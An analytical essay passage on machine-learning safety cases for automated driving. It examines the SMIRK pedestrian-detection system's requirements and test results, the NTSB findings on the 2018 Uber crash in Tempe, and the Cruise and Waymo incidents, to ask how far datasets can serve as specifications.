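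Another requirement is that in 99 percent of five-image sequences, the network misses a pedestrian at most once. The results table instead allows 3 percent of sequences to fail. In the final tests 2.3 percent failed, which meets the table's limit but not the requirement. Borg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. A reviewer can easily find this mistake because they published both limits, but could not have found it from a dataset alone.

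### A road worker and the safety cage

SMIRK's pedestrians come from the simulator's object catalogue, which has eight suitable figures: six adults in casual or business clothes, a boy and a male road worker. Each figure walks or runs through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances, 4,928 in total. Another 100 scenarios show spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders.

The team trained the detector on only three of the figures and kept the woman in business clothes, the boy and the road worker for the final tests. This was sensible, since testing on the training figures would have shown little about how the detector performed on people absent from its training data. Engineers who had not developed the detector ran the final tests on 208,884 images.

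Without the safety cage, the detector missed 210 pedestrians within 80 metres and raised 330 false alarms. With the cage, false alarms fell to 23, but misses rose to 2,972. In the published breakdown, which covers all distances, the cage added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 were images of men, and the only man in the final test set was the road worker.

This probably happened because he did not look enough like the three people in the training data. The cage was designed to reject unfamiliar objects, and the autoencoder sometimes classed a man in work clothes as unfamiliar. Once the cage has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the scenario, so a single rejection could prevent the car from braking. In the whole-system tests, the car braked in all four scenarios with the road worker. Four successes are weak evidence, though, because the cage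 and detector together missed him in nearly 4 percent of his images.

SMIRK braked in all 25 of the main pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at almost full speed. SMIRK never braked for the geometric shapes.

### Where the argument depends on judgement

Borg and colleagues can show that their images satisfy the data requirements, because scripts generated the images and the simulator supplied perfect labels. They cannot show in the same way that the requirements are sufficient, so they rely on an inspection. Engineers from the participating organisations read the document separately, met to compare findings, and then checked that the authors had corrected the problems. The AMLAS guidance states that data alone cannot guarantee that the trained network will meet its safety requirements.

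The team also had to decide what counts as a detection, and required the predicted box and the true box to share at least half of the total area they cover. Under this rule, a predicted box that fits a distant child poorly counts as a false alarm, even though braking for the child would be right. Borg and colleagues found that newcomers struggled with this and recommend training for everyone on a project who has to interpret such results.

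Choosing the mix of pedestrians required an ethical judgement. Men are 57 percent of the pedestrians who die in Swedish collisions, women 31 percent and people under 20 about 12 percent. The team chose a similar mix but raised the share of women to 37.5 percent so that the detector would not work worse for them. The dataset could have been representative of the population, of all accidents or of fatal accidents, and each choice would have given different proportions.

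At the end, three of the authors met and agreed that SMIRK had passed the tests for its two main machine-learning requirements. Conventional safety cases also need decisions like this, but their reviewers can compare the code with a specification at each step.

### How a narrow domain makes the argument possible

The argument is coherent because SMIRK has a very narrow operational design domain. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. The pedestrian must be upright, which excludes anyone sitting or lying on the road.

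These limits solve the problem of completeness, at least formally. Nobody can list every type of pedestrian on real roads, but "pedestrian" in SMIRK's data requirements effectively means one of the eight figures in the catalogue. Counting is therefore enough to check that the data include every type.

Each image shows a single pedestrian because the domain allows only one, which excludes a parent holding a child's hand or a queue at a bus stop. To allow two people, SMIRK's developers would have to change the domain, generate new images, probably retrain the network and repeat the tests. They might also have to reconsider what counts as a detection when one person partly hides another.

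A narrow domain is a reasonable way to start, and real companies limit their services to particular cities and weather. But they can't control who enters the road, and a wheelchair user may appear even in the places and weather they have chosen. Excluding wheelchair users from a real car's domain would make the safety case easier to write without making those people any safer.

### The crash in Tempe

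On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had done.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

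| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
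| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

For most classes, the software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along that lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

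Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving sideways. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 4.5 metres in three seconds, more than the width of a typical lane. A program that kept her positions could have predicted, without classifying her, that she would move into the car's path.

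The software had no typical goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. The NTSB's report gives two accounts of how this affected the crash. One passage says that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. Another says that the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing there. The second account fits better with the report's description of the design. The software could predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did in her case.

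### Why the car did not brake

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Avoiding a collision would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the limit Uber had set. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second in such cases, so that it would not brake violently for false alarms and the employee could take over. After that second, braking within the limit still could not prevent a collision. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard only to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

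The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from her when the emergency began. Police found in tests that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it from 43 mph in about 21 metres if the brakes had responded at once. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly.

Uber had also switched off the emergency brake that Volvo builds into the car, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

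The NTSB named the employee's inattention as the probable cause. She had been streaming a video on her phone, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its drivers, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

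### How much the concept had to do with it

The concept of a pedestrian played a part, but probably a small one. Guidelines differ on how to label someone pushing a bicycle, so a network trained under unclear rules might well switch between "pedestrian" and "bicycle". That would not explain why this software classified a woman walking beside a bicycle as "vehicle" or "other", since she would not be labelled a car under any labelling guideline.

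The training data may have contributed more, since a dataset with few people pushing bicycles across dark roads could lead to this kind of confusion. However, the NTSB's statement of the causes doesn't mention training data. In a later simulation of the crash, Uber's newer software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. The task was therefore possible with those sensors, but Uber had changed several things by then, so the simulation doesn't show that better data made the difference.

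The best-supported technical explanation for the crash is the design of the rest of the system. Because of that design, the software failed to predict a simple movement when its classification kept changing, then delayed braking once the danger was clear. Afterwards Uber made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, removed the one-second delay, and let the car brake hard even when this could only make an impact less severe. None of these changes requires defining "pedestrian" in terms of pixels.

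The missing requirement, "People may cross the road anywhere", was also easy to write. Uber's drivers had reported such crossings, and the company trained its drivers to expect them. A critic of relying on data can fairly say that a written requirement would have helped more than another 100,000 labelled images.

Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the company's records list no earlier crash in which one hit a pedestrian. If the trips were independent, the 3/*n* bound would be about one such crash in 17,000 trips. That bound is far too weak to show that a car is safe, and an employee was supposed to be ready to intervene on every trip.

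### People and objects in unexpected positions

A driverless car from the company Cruise seriously injured a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver had hit her first and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked but ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it was designed to do after a side impact, and dragged her about 20 feet.

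Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that one of the car's cameras still had her feet and lower legs in view while she was underneath. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them as a person. The case resembles the one in which Salay and Czarnecki's anatomical condition fails because the person's head is hidden. Everyone would agree that a person was there, but the image showed only part of her, in a position that few datasets are likely to include.

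Better labels might have helped, but a simpler remedy was a rule that the car must not move after a serious collision until somebody has checked what happened. Such a rule protects a person under the car even if the detector never learns to recognise people there. That November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded to collisions.

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle. Nobody was hurt. In a recall two months later, Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck persistently faced different ways. As in Tempe, the error was in predicting what an object would do next; whether a pickup is a vehicle was not in dispute.

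These cases show that a perception component can fail on clear instances of a concept, not just disputed ones such as skateboards and scooters. They do not show how often such failures occur, because investigators write detailed reports mainly about crashes that attract attention.

### Datasets as specifications and as evidence

Engineers use datasets both to specify what a network should learn and to test whether it has learned it. SMIRK's training images partly serve as a specification, because the network learns what a pedestrian looks like only from these images. SMIRK's final test images are evidence that the network learned this well enough. Article 10 of the AI Act applies the same quality criteria to both training and test data.

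But none of these standards or laws lets a dataset replace the written requirements. SMIRK's safety case begins with a sentence about braking, and engineers check the images against 20 written data requirements. This is close to the moderate position of Delseny and colleagues, who count the dataset as one part of the specification.

Using data in both ways is risky when the training and test images share a source. SMIRK's training and test sets contain different people, but all of them come from one catalogue, and the data requirements describe what that catalogue contains. The catalogue has no wheelchair user, so neither set includes one, and a reviewer who checks the images against the data requirements finds nothing missing. To find such gaps, somebody has to compare the catalogue with the people who use country roads.
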